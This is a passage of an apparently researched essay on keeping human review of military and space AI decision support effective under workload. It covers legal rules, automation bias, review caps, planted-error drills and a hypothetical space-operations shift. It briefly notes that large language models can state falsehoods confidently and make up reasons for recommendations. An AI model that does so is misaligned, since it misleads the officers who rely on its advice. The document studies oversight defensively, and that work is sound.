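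Her office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. But most teams had taken at least first steps, some projects were at an early stage, and the sample was too small to represent all the projects. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. In 2023 the division that helps teach the tenets got permission to hire ten people. By February 2026, a month after another memo announced that the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force, the division had filled three of those posts.

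The June memorandum also applies to AI that gives advice. It requires AI in national security to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor the system and take corrective action, and it orders a training curriculum. It also makes commanders accountable, but that clause is about free speech, surveillance and privacy. The memorandum doesn't specify how carefully a commander should check a proposed target.

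The most relevant American text is the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. The April 2026 revision isn't public, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg's story as carried by NDTV, reports that the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tool they use. It also anticipates a shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. These statements can both be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a future change. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but doesn't supply any.

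Other countries have accepted a similar but weaker commitment. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The State Department has said that it covers decision support. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and be less prone to automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it addresses automation bias through training, which improves competence but doesn't give anyone more time.

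The duty of precaution is older and much stronger. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Italy has ratified the protocol. The United States hasn't, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The duty applies equally whether a decision is based on AI advice or a scout's report.

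States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander with four minutes is therefore required to check less than one with a week. This is reasonable when the enemy forces the speed, but it could also let a force reduce its obligations by choosing to act faster. The UN mission evidently didn't accept that excuse at Minab, where the attackers chose when to strike.

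The duty applies only to attacks, which the protocol defines as acts of violence, so it may not cover jamming a satellite. It does not cover a commander's decision to move a satellite on bad advice. Lawyers also dispute how rules written mainly to protect civilians on land apply in orbit.

### Geneva, Brussels and Rome

A UN expert group in Geneva has spent years working on rules for autonomous weapons. Its drafts call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and include a clause on automation bias. The group had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before a review conference in November 2026, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

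The conference gave the group two more years to develop that instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed (The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)). Because the conference works by consensus, any one of these opponents could block a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the outcome.

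Even a binding treaty might have little effect on the commander in the example. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and a commander intervenes by approving a recommendation.

The EU's AI Act goes into more detail about oversight but doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For high-risk civilian systems, it requires that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Employers and other users must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A product sold for both military and civilian use must comply for the civilian use, so a space command might benefit indirectly from its better documentation.

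Italy's 2025 AI law similarly excludes the armed forces' national defence activities, though the forces must still respect the fundamental rights in the constitution. D'Urso and Giosafatto's proposed limit on what people delegate to machines would therefore have to come from military rules.

### No limit on load

| Rule | Does it cover AI advice? | Legal force | Conditions for oversight that it names |
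|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No, only weapon systems | Binding within the Pentagon | Information, competence, a way to switch the system off |
| Pentagon AI principles and tenets | Yes | Department policy; the tenets are guidance | Information, competence, a way to switch the system off |
| June 2026 memorandum | Yes | Binding on US agencies | Competence, ability to monitor and correct |
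| Joint targeting doctrine, 2026 | Yes | Official doctrine | Warns of over-reliance; full text not public |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Not binding | Information, competence, a way to switch the system off |
| UN expert group's draft | No, only autonomous weapons | Undecided | Human judgement and control, automation bias; still under negotiation |
| Duty of precaution | Yes, if the decision is an attack | Binding | Information, a duty to cancel; time only through "feasible" |
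| EU AI Act and Italian AI law | No, both exclude defence | None for military use | None for military use |

None of the public texts sets a maximum workload, a minimum rest period or a minimum review time. Armed forces may have separate rules on crew rest, but the oversight rules don't require anyone to meet them before approving AI advice. Such limits are possible in principle. American airline pilots, for example, must have ten hours' rest before they report to fly. A minimum review time would be harder to write, because five minutes would be a modest requirement for a planned strike but would be disastrous if a missile were due to arrive in four minutes.

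The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't give an officer a maximum number of items per hour to cite when superiors ask for more. A lawyer could fairly argue that it already implies a limit, because an exhausted officer handling 30 items an hour isn't exercising judgment.

Authority is also weaker than the table suggests. A switch lets an operator stop a machine, but it doesn't protect an officer who stops it when a general wants more targets. Of these rules, the duty of precaution comes closest to helping because it can oblige the officer to refuse, but only once the officer knows that something is wrong.

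### Redesigning review for machine speed

Summers (War on the Rocks, 2026) thinks that Western forces can't keep their present form of oversight and also use AI targeting at full speed. A thousand strikes in a day leaves about 86 seconds for each decision, so approval risks becoming a formality. Like the earlier estimate from the Iran strike totals, that figure assumes a single approver. The software's pace makes review a formality only if commands don't add reviewers, but saving staff is one of the main reasons to buy the software.

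Summers's better argument is that faster data processing doesn't settle some of the questions a reviewer has to answer. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise. Summers imagines an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks, and who is about to leave for an unknown place. Someone has to weigh losing the chance to strike him against wrecking the talks. In orbit, a commander might have to weigh a satellite's safety against the chance that jamming the visiting spacecraft starts a conflict.

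Summers proposes redesigning oversight around AI. A second system would act as a permanent critic, testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Suppose a targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations in a day and 50 are wrong. The critic flags 40 of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 60 correct ones. A single reviewer who looked only at the 100 flagged cases would have over 14 minutes for each, ten times as long as if they reviewed all 1,000, but would not see the other ten wrong recommendations.

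Now suppose that half of the 50 mistakes come from a false record in a database that both systems use, and that the critic can't detect any of those. It flags 20 mistakes, and the other 30 get past without anyone checking them. The school at Minab was recorded as a military site, so a critic that relied on those records could have approved it as a target too. Summers's proposal therefore depends on giving the critic different evidence, such as recent images, and not just a different prompt. Summers wants these systems to be auditable, but admits that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

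### Options framed in advance

Other writers worry more about what happens before approval than about the approval itself. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) divide AI systems into five levels of autonomy. Both work at the US National Defense University but write in their own names.

At level one, the software gathers data and makes recommendations, and the person controls the analysis. At level two, it ranks options and shapes courses of action, so it influences how the person sees the problem before deliberating. At level three, it carries out limited tasks and adjusts them while a person supervises, and supervision tends to become passive. At level four, people influence the system mainly by designing and authorising it. At level five, the system adapts and directs itself, and no human exercises judgement at the point of action.

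Most of the course-of-action tools that space commands are buying would be at level two, and Raft's replanning software could reach level three. At level two, a person still approves the plan but may have very few options to choose from. If software generates 300 options, as in the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, and shows the commander the three it ranks highest, the commander sees 1 per cent of them. This helps if the ranking is good, but if it leaves out the risk of escalation, a better option may be ranked 40th, and the commander won't see it however carefully they study the three.

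The five levels are a way of sorting systems, not a finding. Annett and Giordano write that early intelligence tools have already narrowed people's choices in this way, but they give no measurements. Staff officers also narrow the commander's choices, as the Army's seven steps show. It is not known whether software narrows them more than a staff does, or in ways that are harder to notice. Finding out would take an experiment that compares the two.

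Their definition of meaningful human involvement has a loophole as well. It requires a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's output, either when the decision is made or through "upstream design authority". An engineer who set the system's limits two years ago could satisfy the second option. Design authority may be the only kind of control available over a very fast weapon, but it doesn't help a commander who has an immediate decision to make.

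Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) later suggested a different division of labour in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*. Machines would observe, interpret and act at their own speed, while a person would set the goals and limits and still make the decision. Their subject is warfare over information and beliefs, but space commanders face the same choice. Someone who steps in only for the decision may again be out of the loop and not know enough to make it.

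### When waiting costs lives

The opposite view is that slow review also kills people. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September 2026 US directive on defences against drones tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The directive also requires a signed explanation for any rejected request, which makes refusing more work. It covers the approval of equipment, not AI advice, but the reasoning about delay applies to both.

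Whether to wait depends on the decision. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong and d the chance that a review would catch it. W is the harm from acting on wrong advice, q the added chance that the delay loses the satellite, and S the harm from losing it. Leaving aside good advice that the reviewer wrongly rejects, the review is worth its delay if

p × d × W > q × S

Suppose 5 per cent of the advice is wrong and a review catches 60 per cent of those errors. If acting on wrong advice is as bad as losing the satellite, the review is worthwhile as long as the delay adds less than 3 percentage points to the chance of losing the satellite. That is easily true for a routine collision warning with a week to go, but almost certainly not for a missile four minutes away. If acting wrongly could start a war and is ten times as bad as losing the satellite, the threshold rises to 30 points.

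The argument from speed therefore holds for missile defence but is weak for most of what a space command does. People often apply it too broadly, as when the new targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. The number q is also hard to know during a crisis, and an anxious staff will probably overestimate it.

### Decisions to keep from the machine

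Some people would rather rule out certain uses of AI altogether. Anews reports that the coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Anthropic, whose model the Pentagon has used, fell out with it partly because the company insisted that people make the final decision to use force. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. All three positions would still allow AI to advise the person who decides.

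A ban on AI advice needs a different argument. The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that machines shouldn't make evaluative judgements, such as whether someone is suspicious, because nobody can verify the answer. Judging hostile intent in orbit seems to be a clear case, because intent is so rarely confirmed that neither officers nor developers can learn how often the software is right.

This is a good reason not to let software label a satellite "hostile", but a weaker reason to ban software that lists the facts for and against, since the officer can check those. The distinction may be less clear in practice, because the order of the facts can also push a tired reader towards a conclusion. People judge intent badly too, so a ban could leave a commander with nothing better than a guess.

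Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that critics and regulators should not treat military AI as one thing, because an objection to one type of system may not apply to another. They list framing effects, automation bias and harm to civilians among the concerns about decision support, but they also cite a defence of deferring to such systems under certain conditions. Their advice to distinguish between systems is useful for drafting prohibitions, because a rule against "AI in targeting" could cover both a program that chooses people to kill and one that checks whether a building has become a school.

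### Who answers for a decision nobody could check?

American doctrine holds the commander responsible whatever tool the staff used. Suppose a commander approves a strike in 86 seconds based on a false record, with no contrary evidence on the screen and no time to look for any. The commander is still responsible in the sense of having to explain the decision and accept its consequences, which is part of the job. Responsibility can also mean deserving blame, but that normally requires a fair chance to have acted differently, which this commander may not have had.

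Criminal law mostly follows the second meaning. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An honest mistake based on bad advice is therefore seldom a crime. There may be no guilty party at all, because the developers didn't choose the target and the commander didn't know it was the wrong one.

An officer can still face military discipline and public blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, although they had little control over it. An officer who signs 30 approvals an hour could easily end up in that position, because the signature makes it look as if somebody checked and lets others blame the person who signed.

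One way to assign blame is to look at earlier choices. A driver who falls asleep can't steer, but is still to blame for setting off exhausted. Similarly, a commander who accepts a tempo that rules out checking can be blamed for that choice, even if the later mistake was impossible to spot. This reasoning applies to a senior commander who could have asked for more reviewers or fewer targets, but not to a watch officer who was handed the queue with the shift. In the watch officer's case, the blame belongs to whoever set the workload, cut the review staff or fielded the software without adequate tests. But when many people each contributed a little, investigators may find it hard to hold any of them to account.

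States are still responsible under international law for what their armed forces do, whether a person or a program made the mistake. For collisions in orbit, though, the 1972 Liability Convention makes a state pay for damage to another state's satellite only if the state or its people were at fault. The convention doesn't define fault. If a commander moved a satellite into someone else's path on a machine's advice, lawyers would have to argue whether failing to check that advice was a fault, and whether it still was if the commander had no time to check.

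## Which measures keep human checking effective under load?

Commanders may have no time to check a recommendation during an attack but plenty the week before, so some measures move work into that quieter time. Others reduce what each person has to check or try to make each check better. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from hospitals and laboratories rather than space crews.

### Rules made before the crisis

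An advance rule fixes what people or software will do if certain conditions arise. A commander might order that a satellite move if the collision probability is above 1 in 10,000 and the other operator hasn't replied by 12 hours before the encounter. The commander still exercises judgement, but while writing the rule, when lawyers and engineers are available and staff can test it on past cases.

The US Navy limits automation in one of its fastest decisions, when to fire at missiles approaching a ship. Its Close-in Weapon System, a defensive gun, can fire by itself, but crews turn on that mode only under strict conditions. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), a report by Emelia Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends similar rules for AI decision support.

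The best evidence that written preparation helps under pressure comes from surgery. In a 2013 study by Alexander Arriaga and colleagues, 17 operating-room teams handled 106 simulated emergencies. The teams missed 6 per cent of the critical steps with a crisis checklist and 23 per cent without one. But each of those emergencies had a checklist written for it in advance, which isn't possible for an approach unlike any seen before.

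Rules also fail when their conditions are too broad, as with the criteria that led a Patriot battery to mistake a Tornado jet for a missile. In orbit, an opponent who works out the rule can exploit it by staying just below the threshold, or by crossing it repeatedly until the satellite has wasted its propellant. A rule therefore needs an expiry date and a list of circumstances in which the decision goes back to a person. CSET likewise wants commanders to be able to reverse a system's deployment, and to adjust or end it when conditions change. Someone then has to watch for those changes, which adds to the monitoring work.

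### Fewer items, more people

A cap limits how many recommendations one person may review in an hour. For an officer who needs eight minutes for each, the queue calculation suggests a cap of about five. American medical laboratories already work under a similar limit. Congress passed a law in 1988 after press reports that some laboratories were rushing cervical smear tests. The rules under that law let a technician examine no more than 100 slides by eye in a day, over at least eight hours, which allows an average of nearly five minutes per slide.

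Unlike slides, which can usually wait until tomorrow, the sixth warning in an hour may need review immediately. A cap therefore has to come with a plan for sending the surplus to another reviewer, leaving it for the next shift or handling it by a rule set in advance. Otherwise a busy crew will ignore the cap or get around it by bundling several recommendations into one. The laboratory rule also doesn't establish the right number for a watch officer.

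Adding reviewers would offset only a small part of the staffing that AI saves. The Army's 20-person Maven team matched the output of a 2,000-person cell. Ten extra checkers would bring the team to 30, still only 1.5 per cent of the cell's size. It would probably be harder to find ten people with the right training than to pay them.

A second reviewer may add little when both people look at the same screen. Suppose the first reviewer misses 40 out of 100 wrong recommendations, 30 because the display lacks the evidence against them and 10 through inattention. A second reviewer at the same display can catch at most the 10. With a separate source, such as raw tracking data, the second reviewer could also catch some of the 30. People may also check less carefully when they know somebody else is checking. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews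 were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated directions and to miss problems the automation hadn't flagged.

Rest rules can backfire if a command doesn't add staff. In 2004 Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reported that junior doctors in intensive care made 36 per cent more serious errors on a traditional schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more than on one without them. But a larger trial that Landrigan led, published in 2020, found that doctors made more serious errors after their hospitals dropped the long shifts. On the new schedule each doctor looked after an average of 8.8 patients, up from 6.7, and the increase in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. A space command could easily make the same mistake if it sends a tired officer home and gives the queue to a colleague. Rest rules should also go by hours worked and slept, because tired people are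 poor judges of their own condition.

Shorter shifts mean more handovers, and information can get lost in each one. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a structured handover in nine children's hospitals, and medical errors fell by 23 per cent without the handovers taking noticeably longer. The study compared results before and after the change, so other changes may have helped. In a space operations cell, the outgoing officer could add to the handover which recommendations the crew rejected and why, and which assumptions it has not confirmed. But the new crew may also adopt the old crew's interpretation without questioning it.

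### Judging before seeing the advice

Most decision support shows its answer first and then asks a person to confirm or change it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the reverse order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. A supposed AI gave assessments that fitted the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them before making their own judgement. However, each person saw only one wrong assessment and had no queue of other cases waiting.

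An early judgement, like the one the West Point cadets had to make, gives people something to compare with the machine's answer and makes disagreement visible.

The extra step takes time, which matters most when time is short. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by solving logic puzzles. In the second experiment, with 316 participants, people under time pressure were quicker when the AI's recommendation came first, but they also relied on it more when it was wrong. The researchers saw no such difference without time pressure.

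If forming an independent judgement adds five minutes to an eight-minute review, an officer can finish at most 4.6 items an hour instead of 7.5. That could be a good trade-off for a collision warning with two days to go but a terrible one for a missile. Swaroop and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that experts who have put effort into their own answer may pay less attention to good advice.

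In one study, people who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. A command could therefore ask only officers with a record of over-reliance to give their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. This would save time but require honest records, and officers might resent the extra step as a punishment.

Designers call such steps "cognitive forcing functions", meaning interruptions that make people think before accepting an answer. Other examples are checklists and a compulsory alternative diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews research showing that the steps that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find most frustrating. Frustrated officers may type anything to get past the screen, leaving a false record of independent judgement in the log.

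A less annoying alternative is to ask people for parts of the answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's answers helped on the items it got right but brought no meaningful gain on those it got wrong. The study found no such imbalance when people worked on subtasks without seeing the AI's answers. Similarly, the watch officer could say whether and when the foreign satellite fired its thrusters before seeing the software's assessment of why.

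Showing how confident the AI is takes less of the officer's time. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), confidence levels helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate. CSET warns that large language models can present false information confidently and make up reasons for a recommendation. An officer who reads those reasons carefully may become more convinced of a wrong answer.

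### Crews that speak up

Crew resource management (CRM) is training in how a team communicates, shares out work and catches its members' mistakes. Airlines developed it after accidents in which the crew of a sound aircraft failed to work together. The 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s on Tenerife was a major reason for its development. Goldberg and Waltz, in *Bridging the Gap* (2025), argue that satellite crews need CRM too. They say these crews have no standard course, although NASA's collision-risk team has had some related training.

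In one of their examples, a collision warning arrives late and a tired senior analyst underestimates it. A junior colleague checks the trajectory and speaks up in time for the satellite to move. The example includes no date or operator, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence. It shows what they want to teach: cross-checks, repeating instructions back, and the confidence to contradict a superior. They also propose regular practice of rarely used emergency procedures.

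In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues reported that surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent in 74 US veterans' hospitals that had given their operating teams similar training, compared with 7 per cent in 34 that hadn't yet done so. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned, and the programme included briefings and checklists as well as classes.

Goldberg and Waltz offer no results from space crews and recommend studying operators before settling the training syllabus. They also rely on the inverted-U curve of stress and performance, which is too vague to show when a crew needs help, but the case for cross-checks doesn't depend on it. The main drawback of training is that it takes already understaffed crews away from the console. It also won't help much if officers get bad appraisals for contradicting a colonel. An officer who has to contradict both the colonel and the software may need even more support.

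### Practice with bad advice

Training that warned people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, so warnings alone aren't enough. Training with actual failures looks more promising. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it make wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

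Airports test their screeners at work by projecting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. A space command could plant wrong recommendations in the queue and remove them before anyone acts. Goldberg and Waltz cite vigilance research that supports a similar practice in drills, because people who never see a real signal stop expecting one.

Planted errors also let a command measure how well people check. An officer who reviews 40 recommendations a shift from software that is 99 per cent accurate would meet about 12 real errors in 30 shifts, and the command might never learn about the ones the officer missed. Planting three errors per shift would add 90 with known answers. If the officer caught 60 of those, the command could estimate a catch rate of 67 per cent, give or take about ten points, which is one of the missing numbers in the team-error formula.

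The planted cases also take up attention, adding three items to the existing 40. Crews may learn to recognise them, which makes the catch rate look better than it is. Crews may also become so suspicious that they reject good advice, so the command should plant some recommendations that look odd but are right. The most serious failure would be somebody acting on a planted error, so it is safer to keep these tests out of the live queue during an actual crisis.

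### Displays that follow the eyes

Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested a display that reacts to where a commander is looking. Twenty-five students, most of them in military training programmes, each commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy, supervising three computer-simulated drone operators across four large displays. Twice in each run, the researchers took them away to do another task and then brought them back to make a decision.

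An eye tracker followed the student's gaze on the main map. If the student failed to notice a crucial change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display added a warning message, a change of colour or a blinking box. If the student was already looking at the right area, the display added nothing. Each student did one run with the cues and one without, and the researchers varied the order.

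The students scored better with the cues on a scale that combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes. But only those who did the run without cues first improved, while the others did about equally well in both runs. Jei and colleagues suggest that people may need some experience before the cues help them.

An ordinary practice effect could produce the same pattern. Suppose practice raises scores by five points on the second run, and the cues also raise them by five. Students who get the cues second improve by ten points, while those who get them first score the same on both runs because practice offsets the loss of the cues. Averaging the difference between runs with and without cues across the two groups removes the effect of practice and leaves five points for the cues. The overall result is therefore still some evidence that the cues work, unless students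 who started with them learned what to watch for and used that knowledge in the second run.

The cues didn't significantly shorten the time students took to decide after an interruption, and 88 per cent of the students later said they hadn't noticed the cues. The researchers believe this is because the cues were unobtrusive, but something else may have caused part of the gain. The sample was small, and the researchers couldn't calibrate the eye tracker properly for two students' runs with the cues.

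The students received no AI advice, so the experiment tested whether people notice changes, not whether they can check such advice. The designers had also decided beforehand which changes mattered. A foreign satellite's new behaviour might not be among them, and an officer can look at a number without taking it in. In a space operations cell, such a display would be most useful for known dangers on a crowded screen, such as a lost link or a new track.

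Other tools would adapt to a person's workload or trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people accept more wrong advice when their trust is high and reject more right advice when it is low, so a system could adjust its support as trust changes. Measuring workload from the body is harder, because physical measures were a poor guide to the effort the F-16 pilots reported. A display that simplified itself on such weak evidence might hide information from an officer who was coping well. Changing the screen during a crisis could also be confusing.

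### What CSET tells commanders

CSET asks commanders to consider what a system's designers built it to do, whether its data support its conclusions, and how its users will understand the output before they use it. CSET trusts predictions based on physics far more than predictions of what people will do, so by its standard software that forecasts a satellite's orbit deserves more trust than software that forecasts the owner's intentions.

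It then makes five recommendations. Commanders should set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a system. They should train operators thoroughly and test those involved in lethal operations. They should regularly certify whole units, using records of how well the system and its users perform. Each unit should have a responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer, to document the system's flaws and the users' mistakes. CSET wants these reports kept in a central, searchable collection and suggests making some public.

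These recommendations come from CSET's analysis, not from a trial. They would give a command several things that the rules on oversight leave vague, including a record of failures and a named person to collect it. Britain has taken a related step. Each main part of the Ministry of Defence has nominated a responsible AI senior officer, according to the MOD's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025). But these officers are senior leaders, and CSET has in mind somebody local whom an operator can ask for help.

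CSET's recommendations deal only indirectly with load. CSET says the speed and number of decisions should match the risks, and it warns against using AI as an excuse to "do more with less", but it doesn't propose a maximum number of reviews or a minimum amount of rest. A unit with certified software and well-qualified operators could still give each operator 30 AI recommendations an hour to review.

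### Oversight as a job

People also have to want to do the checking. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops with 12 people who had experience grading students' work. They had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 answers, which left about 15 seconds for each. Most began by regrading everything but soon found this hopeless, and some felt bored, frustrated or useless.

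When participants designed better screens, they sorted the answers so they could first check borderline cases or those where the AI was unsure. One participant wanted to start with the cases "where they need me most". Two groups removed the button for accepting each answer because it tempted them to grade every one. One group separated finding errors from fixing them, and others added reminders to stop or take a break.

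Faas and colleagues turned these ideas into 12 design considerations, using an existing theory about what makes work satisfying. The work should be varied and meaningful. People should understand the AI and their own role, and get feedback on their decisions. They also need some choice over when and how they check, contact with colleagues and with the people their decisions affect, and a manageable load. The considerations can conflict. For example, feedback about everything an officer hasn't checked might help them set priorities, or it might overwhelm them.

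The workshops didn't measure whether the new screens helped anyone catch more errors, and the grading task didn't involve an emergency. Sorting by the AI's confidence would also hide the cases in which it is confidently wrong, so a reviewer should check a few high-confidence cases at random. A commander can't remove the approval step where the rules require it, but the watch officer could choose from several courses of action and give a reason, which is more interesting than pressing "accept" and harder to do without thinking.

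### A night shift in a space operations cell

A hypothetical cell has a watch officer, an orbital analyst and a commander on call at home. Their software may prompt many kinds of decisions, and four of these decisions illustrate how to divide the work. The times and limits are invented.

| Decision | Reversible? | Time available | Arrangement | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point a telescope at an object again | Yes | 5 minutes | Automatic action within set limits | Other objects go unobserved for longer |
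| Move users from a jammed link to a backup | Mostly | 20 minutes | Approval by one person | Shrinking review times, more planted errors missed |
| Move a satellite to avoid a collision | No, it burns propellant | 30 hours | Approval by two people with separate evidence | The second reviewer never disagrees |
| Jam a foreign satellite that may be hostile | No, it could start a conflict | 6 hours | No AI recommendation | Assessments repeat the software's wording |

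The telescope decision is automatic because a mistake loses a few minutes of observation and the crew can correct it. One operator interviewed about the MACHINA scheduling software wanted a person to approve every schedule, but on a night shift that would use up attention the crew needs for harder decisions. As a compromise, the software may redirect at most 10 per cent of the night's observing time and may not drop anything on the commander's priority list. If gaps in the tracking of other objects grow, the limit is too loose.

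For the jammed link, the watch officer decides alone, because a second approval could take longer than users can go without service, and the crew can switch users back afterward. The officer handles at most five such reviews an hour, or three an hour between 3 and 5 a.m. Any further reviews go to the analyst, then to the commander on call. The software shows its recommendation first because speed matters, but it must also show the evidence for a broken antenna, since the link may have failed without being jammed.

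If the officer's typical review time falls from four minutes to one over a month and the cases are no simpler, the officer may have become more skilled or may have stopped checking. Whether the officer still catches the planted errors can show which. A high acceptance rate is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on how often the software is right. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time, the chance of 200 correct recommendations in a row is about 1 in 28,000, so an officer who has accepted 200 in a row has almost certainly accepted a wrong one. At 99 per cent accuracy, the chance is about 13 per cent, so the same record is much weaker evidence that the officer has accepted an error.

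Agudo and colleagues cite the case of Catalonia, where officials reportedly disagreed only 3.2 per cent of the time with software that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it classed as high risk went on to reoffend. But agreement doesn't prove that people relied on the machine because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, a person whose first judgement matches the advice may have reached the same answer independently. To tell the difference, the command has to record some judgements before people see the advice.

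The collision warning leaves time for two separate checks. The analyst works out the risk from the tracking data and records an answer before seeing the software's recommendation, while the watch officer reviews the proposed manoeuvre. If they disagree or either is unsure, the decision can wait for a rested officer on the day shift, as long as the cell has fixed the latest time the satellite can still move. If the second reviewer agrees with the first every time, and within seconds, the second approval has probably become a formality.

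The software makes no recommendation about jamming, because nobody can check its record of judging hostile intent. It lists what the sensors observed, with times and sources, including any observations that a broken thruster could explain. The commander on call comes in and decides with legal advice, which takes longer. If the commander's assessments keep repeating the order and wording of the software's list, or if staff start asking a general chatbot for an assessment, the cell is in effect using untested AI recommendations.

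The table leaves out decisions that are irreversible and must be made very fast, such as what to do when a satellite one kilometre away starts to close in. The commander can cover these with an advance rule, approving an escape manoeuvre at the start of the shift for the watch officer to order if the other satellite comes within a set distance. If the crew uses the rule every week, either the distance is too large or the opponent has worked it out.
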